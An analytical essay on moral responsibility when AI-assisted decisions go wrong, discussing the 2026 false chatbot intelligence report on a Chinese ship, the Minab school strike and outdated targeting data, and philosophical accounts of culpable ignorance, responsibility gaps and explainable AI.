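Bovens's phrase for shared contributions to a wrong decision, the "problem of many hands", comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, Thompson argued that because many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result. He preferred to ask what each official personally did or failed to do, and what excuse each had. He rejected both blaming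 whoever is at the top for everything that happens below and blaming the organisation as a whole.

In the freight company's case, a clerk misfiled the shipments, the analyst skipped the shipping papers, the reviewer confirmed only that the endnotes matched the text, and a sanctions official froze the assets. The analyst, the reviewer and the official could each have prevented the harm by opening the shipping papers. Each can truthfully say that the others could have prevented it too, but this doesn't reduce anyone's fault to a third, because each skipped a check that would have been enough by itself.

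Adding reviewers may not help. Let v be the chance that the material in front of the reviewers contains some sign of the error, c the chance that any one of them notices the sign, and n the number of reviewers. If they work independently, the chance that at least one catches the error is

v × (1 − (1 − c)ⁿ)

| Reviewers | v | c | n | Chance of catching the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer with the right documents | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 80% |
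| Four careful reviewers with the right documents | 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 99.8% |
| Four who each expect the others to check | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 59% |
| Four careful reviewers whose documents seldom show the error | 0.3 | 0.8 | 4 | 30% |

Four reviewers who rely on one another to catch errors do worse than one who knows that nobody else will check. If the documents contain no trace of the error, the number of reviewers makes no difference. Two cases from 2026 show how far a wrong claim can spread under these conditions.

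### The false report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September, citing four people familiar with it.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an article for a shipping news site, describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot reportedly combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also had AI write up the result as a standard intelligence report.

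The intelligence about the manifest came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *US military AI hallucination “almost started a war” with China* (2026). So the chatbot's answer probably started from real reporting, and a reader who traced the report back to Hawaii would have found a real source that did not support the claim about nuclear components.

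The military prepared to intercept the ship. In the CNN story quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four sources described these plans, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said that military aircraft were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had made it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgment, and China could have responded to a boarding in other ways.

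Using AI to write up the findings probably made the false claim harder to question. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. An analyst who writes a report unaided has to decide which source supports each sentence, and sometimes discovers that none does. Experienced readers could therefore treat a well-formed report as weak evidence that someone had matched its claims to sources. The format is now even weaker evidence of this, because a language model can produce it for a claim that nobody has traced to a source.

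Because the chatbot had combined its sources, someone without access to the intercepts also could not tell whether the claim about the cargo came from them, from a public website or from neither. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who recommends the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. That is good advice, but the chatbot's answer already drew on two types of intelligence, so it could easily have seemed to pass that test.

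It is unclear from public accounts whether the report disclosed the use of AI. Officials learned of it only when they examined the report closely, which suggests that any disclosure was easy to miss. The analyst may not have broken a rule on verification. According to Schuler, CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

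The last check prevented the boarding, but officials made it when armed personnel were already getting ready and aircraft were flying. The analyst could have compared the answer with the manifest intelligence before anyone else saw it. Officials had an unusually strong reason to look again, because the next step was to board a Chinese ship by force. A wrong report that leads only to surveillance or a frozen bank account may never get that scrutiny, so the errors that become public are probably a poor sample of the errors that occur.

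CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or, Feng reports, whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify the ship's destination. The analyst's exact question and the chatbot's exact answer are not public, nor is why officials reopened the report, who, if anyone, approved it before release, or whether the military disciplined anyone. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP.

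These gaps make it hard to judge the analyst. An analyst who put classified material into an unapproved commercial chatbot and forwarded the answer unread would deserve considerable blame. One who used a tool supplied by the agency and saw a plausible answer with a citation beside it would have a better excuse, and whoever approved the tool would have more to explain.

News of the episode spread in much the same way as the false report. The articles by Schuler, Feng and the others all rest on CNN's four anonymous sources, so five articles are no better evidence than one. Details also changed in the retelling. The Straits Times' article attributes the misidentification to the chatbot, but its one-line summary attributes it to the analyst. The World Socialist Web Site added, without offering evidence, that the user's prejudices had "no doubt" influenced the chatbot.

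### The school in Minab

The false claim about the ship reached people who were ready to act on it. In Minab, a city in southern Iran, a US analyst had recorded the correct information years earlier, but the people who needed it never received it.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US cruise missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. The building had once been part of a military base, next to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. The US broadcaster NPR reviewed commercial satellite images, and its review, in Michigan Public's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026), suggested that the missiles hit the school during a precision strike on the neighbouring military complex. Within days, NPR raised the possibility that the targeting information was outdated.

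Reports of the death toll differ. NPR reported about 165 dead in early March, CBS News gave Iran's figure as 175, and *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, gave 168. Airwars, a group that documents civilian casualties, has the most detailed count. Its article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* quotes the Associated Press (AP) as reporting that Airwars identified 157 of the dead, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger and 34 were adults, including 26 school staff. Airwars counted only people it could identify from open sources such as published testimonies, so the true number may be higher.

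The US had classified a building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site, which had become a school by then, and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. It was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

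That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised long-standing deficiencies in the system. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The Decoder also reports a similar problem outside Minab, in Syria, where some of the military's target data in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

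A database entry is like a signed report. Someone once decided that the building was a naval facility, and later users relied on that decision without seeing its basis. The entry may well have been correct at the time, but sites change, and an entry with no expiry date looks as reliable after seven years as on the first day. If 1 per cent of sites changed use each year and nobody updated the entries, almost 7 per cent would be wrong after seven years. The US reportedly hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war. If all of them had come from seven-year-old entries, about 200 would have been misdescribed at that rate, though few of those would be schools.

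### Where someone could have caught the error

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the checks that US targets normally pass through, based on interviews with former military leaders and others. Together with The Decoder's account, this gives at least seven points at which a person could have intervened:

| When | Who could have caught the error | What is known |
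|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The analyst who noticed the changes | Recorded them in a tool that did not feed the target database |
| After 2019 | Staff who reviewed the building | Reviewed it several times without updating the database |
| 2020 onwards | The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees MIDB and MARS | Had not completed the move to MARS |
| Before the war | Central Command staff and military lawyers who examine the target list | Left the site on the list |
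| 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Reviewers who confirm that targets are legitimate | No public sign that they asked for a computer comparison of old and new images |
| Before approval | Officers who could request "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence | Unclear whether anyone requested it |
| Approval | The commander who decides whether to strike | The strike went ahead |

The rows on the lawyers and the last-minute reviewers reflect usual practice. They don't establish what those people did in this case.

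The 2019 analyst was the only person known to have noticed the changes. The job may have required only recording them in the tool, and the analyst may not have known that the note would go no further. Whoever left the two systems unconnected seems more at fault for that failure than the analyst.

Later reviewers had less information. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but Albergotti's sources say that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared recent pictures with older ones. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the images used were seven years old. That would date them to about 2019, so it is unclear whether they showed the school as it later looked. If every review started from the same entry and the same pictures, v in the formula above was close to zero, and repeating the review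 could not have made up for that.

Checking an outside source would have revealed the school. Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that even Iranian business listings included it. Claude, working within Maven, reportedly suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If 20 reviewers had two eight-hour days to confirm that many, they would have about 19 minutes per target, which is enough for an internet search. The actual number of reviewers and their instructions are not public.

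Target vetting is meant to catch this problem by testing whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career field and said that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to fill its posts. A commander has a duty to verify, but there may be too few people to do it, and the commander did not decide how many to train.

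An explanation from the targeting software would probably not have exposed the mistake, because a faithful one would have cited the database's classification of the building as a naval facility. A reviewer needed a recent picture, the 2019 note or a search engine to learn that the classification was wrong.

### Old data, or too much reliance on Maven?

The first accounts blamed people. According to Klare, The New York Times reported on 11 March that officials thought the strike probably resulted from "human error in wartime" and not from new technology. A week later, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the staff who gather intelligence and compile target lists. He added that AI probably would not have made this error, since it can take in far more information than human analysts and even a simple internet search might have revealed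 the school.

That argument depends on the AI's task. A system that searches the internet for every target might have found the school, but one that ranks targets from the official database would have repeated the database's mistake faster.

In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises its findings that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. The cuts had reached the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians, and the military had relied on Maven for work that used to take human analysts hours. Erfan's headline names only AI and attributes the blame to the Pentagon, but Bloomberg's sources named AI as one of several contributing causes, and the Pentagon had announced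 no such conclusion. The headline of PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) does not mention AI.

Accounts differ on how the school became a target. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably been on a list that the US compiled over decades, and said that AI was mostly for finding unknown or moving targets. Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Both could be true if Maven drew up a list for the first day from sites already in the database, but no public document establishes that it did.

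The military believed the building was a naval facility because of old data. If Bloomberg's sources are right, reliance on Maven helps explain why nobody corrected that belief before the strike. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from treating the cause of the mistake and the failure to correct it as one question, but an officer can consistently blame both the database and the reliance on Maven.

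Updating the database would almost certainly have prevented the strike, because experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have come off the list. Removing Maven might have made no difference, since planners using the same entry and the same pictures could have chosen the same building. Its removal would have helped if slower planning had given someone time to compare images or request vetting. More staff would have helped only if they had looked beyond the database. On the public evidence, outdated information is the better-supported cause, and Maven's contribution is plausible but hard to measure.

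Shanahan told Albergotti that there would be a risk of relying too much on machine outputs and "short-circuiting critical human review". He also held commands responsible for verifying their own intelligence.

Some targeting experts think more automation would reduce such errors. Software could compare every target with a public service such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. This would take little staff time. If the software wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 3,000 legitimate targets, a team of 20 spending 20 minutes on each of the 150 extra cases could finish in two and a half hours. But in 2019, a human analyst produced what amounted to an anomaly report on this building, and it changed nothing. An anomaly report has to reach someone with both the authority to change the database and a duty to respond.

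### An inquiry without published findings

CBS News reported that a preliminary US assessment found the United States had probably carried out the strike. According to PressTV's September article, officials involved in the inquiry said the US knew within hours that its own military was responsible. Erfan writes that President Trump nevertheless publicly blamed Iran before the investigation was close to finished.

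The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying CNN's reporting, adds that the results were still unreleased and that the Pentagon had delayed a separate review of the intelligence. Also in March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask about the use of AI and whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack as a war crime. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that lawmakers demanded the findings again on 13 July. Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility, according to the AP investigation that Airwars describes.

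The review had not been released when Bloomberg reported on it in September. The public knows its conclusions only through unnamed officials, who chose what to disclose and may have been involved in the events. The findings could show who reviewed the building after 2019, which images they saw, whether anyone requested vetting, and how much of the work Maven had taken over. Without those facts, Congress can hold the Pentagon accountable as an institution, but it has no basis for answering Thompson's question about what each official did.

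## When a person who signs is morally responsible

A complete record of what each official did would not settle who deserves blame, because two people can do the same thing but differ in how much they could have known. For example, one analyst might sign the false report on the freight company after checking it against shipping papers that someone had forged, while another signs the same report without opening the papers.

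### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The person must have acted with enough freedom (the control condition) and been sufficiently aware of what they were doing (the knowledge, or epistemic, condition).

Control over whether to sign is normally enough to make the analyst morally responsible, even without control over whether the system flags the freight company, provided that the analyst can really refuse. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, warn designers against "pseudo-choices", which give a person something to click but no meaningful decision. In their experiment, people with only one possible action felt less responsible for a crash. If rejecting a lead merely sends it to a colleague who approves everything,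 the analyst's choice has little effect on what happens to the company.

Pressure can reduce a person's control over a decision without removing it. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a personnel officer who rates job applicants with software she barely understands. Her managers encourage her to use it for every case, and she has neither the training to recognise its limits nor the time to judge applicants herself. Loi and Spielkamp conclude that she is not the only person responsible for the resulting decisions. An analyst with 9.6 minutes for each lead is in a similar position, but can still hold a report back.

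Knowledge is harder to assess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who presses a button on a gym wall, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. Four kinds of awareness may matter in judging John: awareness of what he is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and what he could do instead.

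The analyst has most of this awareness. They know that a false accusation could ruin a company, that the government might freeze its assets, and that they could wait and open the shipping papers. They don't know that this company is innocent. In philosophers' terms, the analyst's act fits two descriptions, "signing a report" and "accusing an innocent company", and the analyst knows only that the first applies. A person can be responsible for an act under one description but not under another.

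### When ignorance is itself a fault

John's ignorance excuses him only if it isn't his own fault. It would be his fault if he had thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", an earlier act or omission that leaves someone without the knowledge they later need. Failing to ask questions before signing can be one too. The analyst could have asked how often the system is wrong, where its customs data came from, and whether anyone had compared the entries with the shipping papers.

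The omission must also be the reason the analyst didn't know. If the clerk's mistake also appears in the shipping papers, opening them would not have revealed it. An analyst who didn't open them was careless, but the carelessness did not cause the false report.

Philosophers disagree most about people who never realise that they should ask. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) sets out two rival views. Volitionism holds that people are culpable for their ignorance only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better. Attributionism holds that they are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. If the analyst skips the papers out of habit, without thinking about the company, a volitionist would excuse this unless the habit began with a choice the analyst knew was wrong. An attributionist would ask whether an analyst who cared about innocent companies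 would have formed such a habit.

If the analyst didn't know that they should check, a volitionist has to ask whether that ignorance was also culpable, and so on back to a moment when the analyst knowingly did wrong. Such moments may be rare, in which case hardly anyone who acts in ignorance deserves blame, a conclusion most philosophers reject. Rudy argues in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* that volitionism relies on too narrow an idea of control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William FitzPatrick asks whether the person could reasonably have been expected to find out, given their abilities and opportunities, and failed to because of a vice such as laziness or overconfidence.

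FitzPatrick's test suits the analyst better because it takes working conditions into account. An analyst with an hour to spare and the papers one click away has a poor excuse for not reading them. After 200 correct leads in a row, however, some of an analyst's confidence is reasonable, which makes it harder to call a vice.

An unexplained lead also differs from John's button because the analyst can see that the system has given no reasons, whereas John has no idea that there is anything he doesn't know. Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who is unsure whether an act is wrong can be blameworthy for going ahead, even if the uncertainty is not their fault. On this view, the system's opacity doesn't automatically excuse the analyst, and it may give them a reason to look for other evidence.

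### Matthias's responsibility gap

These arguments assume that somebody could have known better. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) argues that when machines learn, sometimes nobody could.

The argument begins with ordinary machines. A manual describes how a machine will behave, so its operator can predict and control it. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

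A learning machine changes its behaviour in use, so no manual can describe exactly what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which causes a considerable financial loss. Nobody gave the lift a wrong command. The manufacturer chose a suitable algorithm and could not have predicted what the lift would learn in this building. Matthias thinks it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not sufficiently control, so in his view no one is responsible for the loss. He also thinks society will not give up such machines, so these cases will multiply.

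Matthias dismisses the remedy of having an expert check every output and take responsibility for it. In a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer, he writes that the system is meant for places that have no expert, and that if every machine could have one, "nobody would need the machine in the first place".

That doesn't follow in intelligence work, where an agency can need both the machine and the expert. Searching 55 million phone records by hand is impossible, but checking one of the machine's leads may take ten minutes. Matthias is more persuasive when he says that people can't supervise a machine that has more information than they do. An analyst who sees only a name and a score is in that position.

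The lift also acts by itself, whereas a lead harms nobody until someone relies on it. The freight company's case therefore always involves a human decision to examine. If there is a responsibility gap, it is because the person who made that decision could not have known enough.

### Responsibility through deployment or office

One reply to Matthias is that someone chose to use the machine. Matthias partly accepts this, since he allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings. Loi and Spielkamp add that delegating a task to a machine is still the delegator's own action. A manager who buys a system knowing that one flag in 20 is wrong, and then gives each analyst 50 flags a day, can foresee that the agency will falsely accuse some companies, though not which ones.

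In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baum, Mantel and colleagues doubt that this reply works in general. So many people build, approve and buy a system that it may be impossible to say which of them is responsible (the problem of many hands). Even a well-tested system can fail when unusual features combine, so perhaps none of these people could have foreseen the error. And if the system was the best that anyone could have built, choosing it was not wrong.

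Baum and colleagues give two reasons for wanting someone to be responsible even if everyone acted well, when the harm may simply be an accident that leaves no gap to close. People who can be blamed have an incentive to decide carefully. Justice also seems to require that someone be responsible, because a person wronged through a system that other people built and used has a complaint that the victim of a natural disaster lacks.

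Both are good reasons to arrange decisions in advance so that somebody can be responsible, but they don't show that anybody deserves blame after a particular error. If the analyst, the developers and the managers all took reasonable care, blaming one of them to satisfy the freight company would be a second injustice.

Another reply is that people can accept responsibility by taking a job. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility for military robots. A person of sufficiently high standing would agree in advance to be responsible for the robots' actions, even if the agreement were the person's only connection to those actions. In exchange, the person would enjoy the prestige of the office.

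This account fits a general or the head of an agency better than an analyst, who gains little prestige from signing and may have no say over which systems the agency buys. It also explains a duty to answer for harm better than it explains blame. Parents who promise to pay for anything their child breaks owe a neighbour for a broken window, but the promise doesn't put them at fault. Likewise, accepting a role can oblige an analyst to appear before a review board without making them guilty of anything.

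Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that people who use opaque systems in war or medicine should initially think of them somewhat as working dogs, and of themselves as "handlers". A handler can't explain everything a dog does, but should know its training, its habits and the conditions in which it becomes unreliable. By this standard, an analyst who knows that the system often confuses companies with similar names, and signs without checking for this, can't use the system's hidden reasoning as an excuse. An analyst who received the software yesterday with no training has a much better excuse.

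### The argument for systems that give reasons

Baum and colleagues think that an analyst needs more than a general acquaintance with the system. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When the stakes are high, there should be someone who can properly be held morally responsible for a harmful decision.
2. Often this requires a human in the loop, meaning a person who receives the system's recommendation and makes the decision.
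3. That person is directly responsible for the decision only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the relevant description.
4. Without the system's reasons, they are often not in that position.
5. The system should therefore often give its reasons.

The second premise rests on the difficulties with blaming developers and buyers. Baum and colleagues qualify it by saying that a fully automated system may be acceptable if the stakes are low, or if handing over to a person would take too long and the machine is clearly safer, as self-driving cars might be in some conditions. They exclude lethal autonomous weapons from this exception because too much is at stake.

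They defend the fourth premise with the case of Herbert, a personnel manager. In the simpler version, Herbert rejects April, a Black applicant, on the recommendation of an accredited system that is biased against Black women. He knows that he is rejecting April but is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for discrimination. If the system had cited her college, her hobbies and her postcode, he might have become suspicious and checked how it rated similar candidates.

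In the second version, Herbert reads the applications first and puts April in his top three. She has relevant experience and excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or its ranking may reflect a pattern that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so according to Baum and colleagues his choice is arbitrary whether he keeps her or drops her. He doesn't know whether following the system would wrong April or ignoring it would harm his company.

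They then pose a dilemma. If the person and the system agree, or the person already has conclusive reasons, the recommendation adds nothing. If they disagree and the person's reasons are inconclusive, the recommendation could improve the decision, but the person can't make the decision responsibly without knowing the reasons behind the recommendation.

For this purpose, Baum and colleagues prefer explanations that state which facts the system treated as reasons, for or against what, and how strongly. Such explanations help the person see where they disagree with the system. Herbert and the system may disagree about a fact, such as how much experience April has, or they may agree on the facts but disagree about what they support. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system might treat the bribe as a reason to disregard the degree and doubt April's integrity, while an unscrupulous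 Herbert might welcome it as a sign of useful connections. A counterfactual explanation, that April would have made the list without the bribe, doesn't show what the system took the bribe to be a reason for.

The same could happen with the freight company. The analyst sees ten years of ordinary trade with hospitals and thinks the company is probably innocent, but the system scores it 0.91. If the system cites eleven shipments of machine parts, the analyst learns that the disagreement is about a fact and knows to check the shipping papers. This works only if the explanation accurately reflects how the system reached its score. Baum and colleagues suggest generating explanations with a simpler model that imitates the original, which can introduce the mismatches that Babic and Cohen describe.

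The dilemma is weaker for leads than for job applications. Herbert had read April's application before he saw the recommendation, but an analyst has usually never heard of the company before the system flags it. The system is therefore useful even if the analyst agrees with the flag. Herbert also has to choose a shortlist, whereas an analyst can often postpone the decision and look for more evidence. If more evidence is available, signing without looking for it may itself be a fault.

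Baum and colleagues can accept this. They distinguish direct responsibility for a decision from indirect responsibility, which comes from being at fault for one's own ignorance. An analyst who neglected an easy check could be indirectly responsible for accusing an innocent company. Their argument is strongest when the analyst has done every available check and still disagrees with the system, because then only the system's reasons could show which of them is mistaken.

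### Is a good track record enough?

Some philosophers deny that the analyst needs those reasons. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out their view before criticising it. Alex John London argues that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain would harm patients. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a doctor can justifiably trust a system that comes from a reliable process. A system that predicted criminality from faces would fail their standard even if it scored well on tests, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

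Stanford's Nigam Shah compares such systems to weather forecasts in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?*, because people don't ask for a causal explanation of a forecast if it is usually right. But Shah thinks the law should require explanations when automated systems deny people jobs, bail or loans. Freezing a company's assets because of a lead is more like refusing a loan than forecasting the weather.

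A system's track record can help to settle a disagreement between the system and an analyst. Suppose that 95 per cent of the system's past leads were right, and that an analyst working alone correctly judges 80 per cent of right leads and 80 per cent of wrong ones. Of 1,000 leads, 950 are right, and the analyst wrongly doubts 190 of them. The other 50 are wrong, and the analyst correctly doubts 40. When the analyst doubts a lead, the system is therefore right in 190 cases out of 230, or about 83 per cent, so following it is not arbitrary even if the analyst does not know its reasons.

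If the analyst is also right 95 per cent of the time, the system is right in only half of their disagreements, so the track record no longer helps. Baum and colleagues answer the objection by conceding that a record can lessen the problem, but they point out that the person and the system may have equally good records, and that for many tasks a record is hard to establish.

An average can also mislead. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 past leads concerned large companies and 891 of those were right, while only 59 of the 100 leads about small companies were right. The overall figure is still 95 per cent, but a lead about a small freight company has a 59 per cent chance of being right. Matthias makes a related point when he writes that even if 97 per cent of lifts run almost perfectly, that figure doesn't rule out errors or settle the question of responsibility.

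Buijsman objects that the critics of explanations measure the wrong thing. An agency acts on what people and systems decide together, and an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. In a 2023 experiment that Buijsman cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive with help from an AI that was right 86 per cent of the time. They were right only 53.9 per cent of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of their disagreements with the AI. People without help were right 55.5 per cent of the time. In a 2022 study of 181 professional recruiters, those with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one. The recruiters with the more accurate system spent less time on each decision and seem to have stopped thinking for themselves.

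The same applies to the system with the 95 per cent record. If an analyst catches 80 per cent of its wrong leads but also rejects 5 per cent of its right ones, about 99 per cent of the signed reports will be right. But the analyst will make about 943 correct decisions per 1,000 leads, fewer than the 950 they would make by signing everything. The agency can't tell from the system's record alone which of these figures it will get, or how much harm the remaining errors will do.

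Buijsman's case for explanations is weaker than the case against relying on accuracy alone. Buijsman acknowledges that common kinds of explanation have brought little or no improvement in most experiments, and that if an opaque system really does lead to better results, its outcomes give no reason to object to it. There may still be other reasons to object, such as a person's ability to contest a decision.

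Buijsman therefore recommends using opaque systems to suggest what to check, and leaving the conclusion to a person. One medical system suggests which tests would reduce uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis, and the doctor makes the diagnosis from the results. The doctor can fully explain the diagnosis without explaining the system. An intelligence system could similarly suggest that the analyst compare certain customs entries with the shipping papers, without calling the freight company a supplier. The analyst would then sign a conclusion based on documents they had read, and would know what they were doing in the sense that Baum and colleagues require.

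### Who is to blame and who must compensate

So far the question has been whether the analyst deserves blame, but the freight company may care more about its money. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, distinguishes between who is to blame when an AI system causes harm and who must provide compensation. It argues that these questions require different information and that answering one doesn't answer the other. It then examines whether the opacity of machine learning models prevents people from answering either.

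In the freight company's case, a board that wants to blame the analyst needs to know what was on the screen, what training the analyst had, and whether the analyst had time to open the papers. It can learn most of this without understanding the model. To blame the developers, it might need to know whether they trained the model on customs records they knew to be unreliable, and how that affected the score. Compensation could require much less. If the agency must pay for losses caused by its false reports, the company only has to show that the report was false and led to the freeze.

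Deciding compensation separately from blame also removes one reason to blame someone. When a harmed company can get compensation only by proving fault, a board that sympathises with the company has a reason to judge the analyst harshly.

### One analyst and a system that is right 95 per cent of the time

Suppose the analyst knows that 95 per cent of the system's past leads were right, receives the flag on the freight company without reasons, and signs. In one version, the analyst has time to open the shipping papers but doesn't, and they would have exposed the clerk's mistake. In the other, the analyst opens them and finds the same mistake there, so everything appears to match. The positions would probably lead to these verdicts:

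| Position | Papers not opened | Papers opened, but also wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Volitionism | The analyst is to blame only if they realised they ought to check, or knowingly caused their own ignorance | Not to blame |
| Attributionism | To blame if they skipped the papers because they cared too little about the company | Not to blame |
| Matthias | The analyst could have checked, so there is no clear gap | Possibly nobody is responsible |
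| Responsibility through deployment | Managers share the blame if they discouraged checking | Managers are to blame only if they ignored a risk they should have reduced |
| Blank-check responsibility | Whoever accepted responsibility in advance | The same person |
| Baum and colleagues | Not directly responsible for accusing an innocent company, but perhaps indirectly | Not responsible |
| Track record | Not to blame, if the 95 per cent holds for leads like this one | Not to blame |

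Buijsman's argument is about how to design the process and doesn't settle whether the analyst is morally responsible. It would count against an agency that asked the analyst only to approve or reject the flag.

When the papers are also wrong, only blank-check responsibility clearly assigns the error to someone who did nothing wrong. The main disagreement is about cases where the analyst didn't open the papers. A defender of the track record can say that relying on a source that is right 19 times in 20 is reasonable and common. But an analyst who signs all 50 leads a day on this basis will sign two or three false reports daily, or about 500 in a working year of 200 days. The analyst doesn't know which companies are innocent but does know that some are. Philosophers who think foreseeing that someone will be harmed is enough for responsibility would not accept this ignorance as an excuse, though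 those who require a more specific belief might.

Whether the analyst should have run that risk depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a false report can do. Opening the papers takes a few minutes, and a frozen account can destroy a company, so the track record is a weak defence here. It would be a good defence if the report led only to another look at the company's records.

The analyst's responsibility also depends on what they signed. If the report states that the company is a supplier, the analyst has vouched for something false. If it states that an automated system flagged the company, that 95 per cent of such flags have been right, and that nobody has compared the shipping papers, every statement in it is true. An official who freezes the company's assets after reading that report knows as much about the risk as the analyst did and has decided to take it.

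## How explanations change who gets blamed

People may misjudge whether an analyst deserves blame. After the government freezes an innocent company's assets, a review board, a newspaper or a congressional committee has to decide who was at fault. It usually has incomplete evidence, and it always knows how the case turned out. If the system displayed reasons beside its flag, those reasons are part of the evidence. But many systems display only a score, and the best-known account of blame in automated systems concerns machines that gave their operators too little information.

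### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the people who operate automated systems can protect the technology much as the front of a car protects the driver by crumpling in a crash. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over the system, and the technology keeps its reputation.

The main example from aviation is Air France Flight 447, which crashed on its way from Brazil to France in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured its airspeed. The autopilot needed those readings, so it disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled back on the stick, which raised the nose, although the remedy for a stall is to lower it. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall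 warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback the aircraft gave them. American news reports focused on the pilots. A CNN article mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

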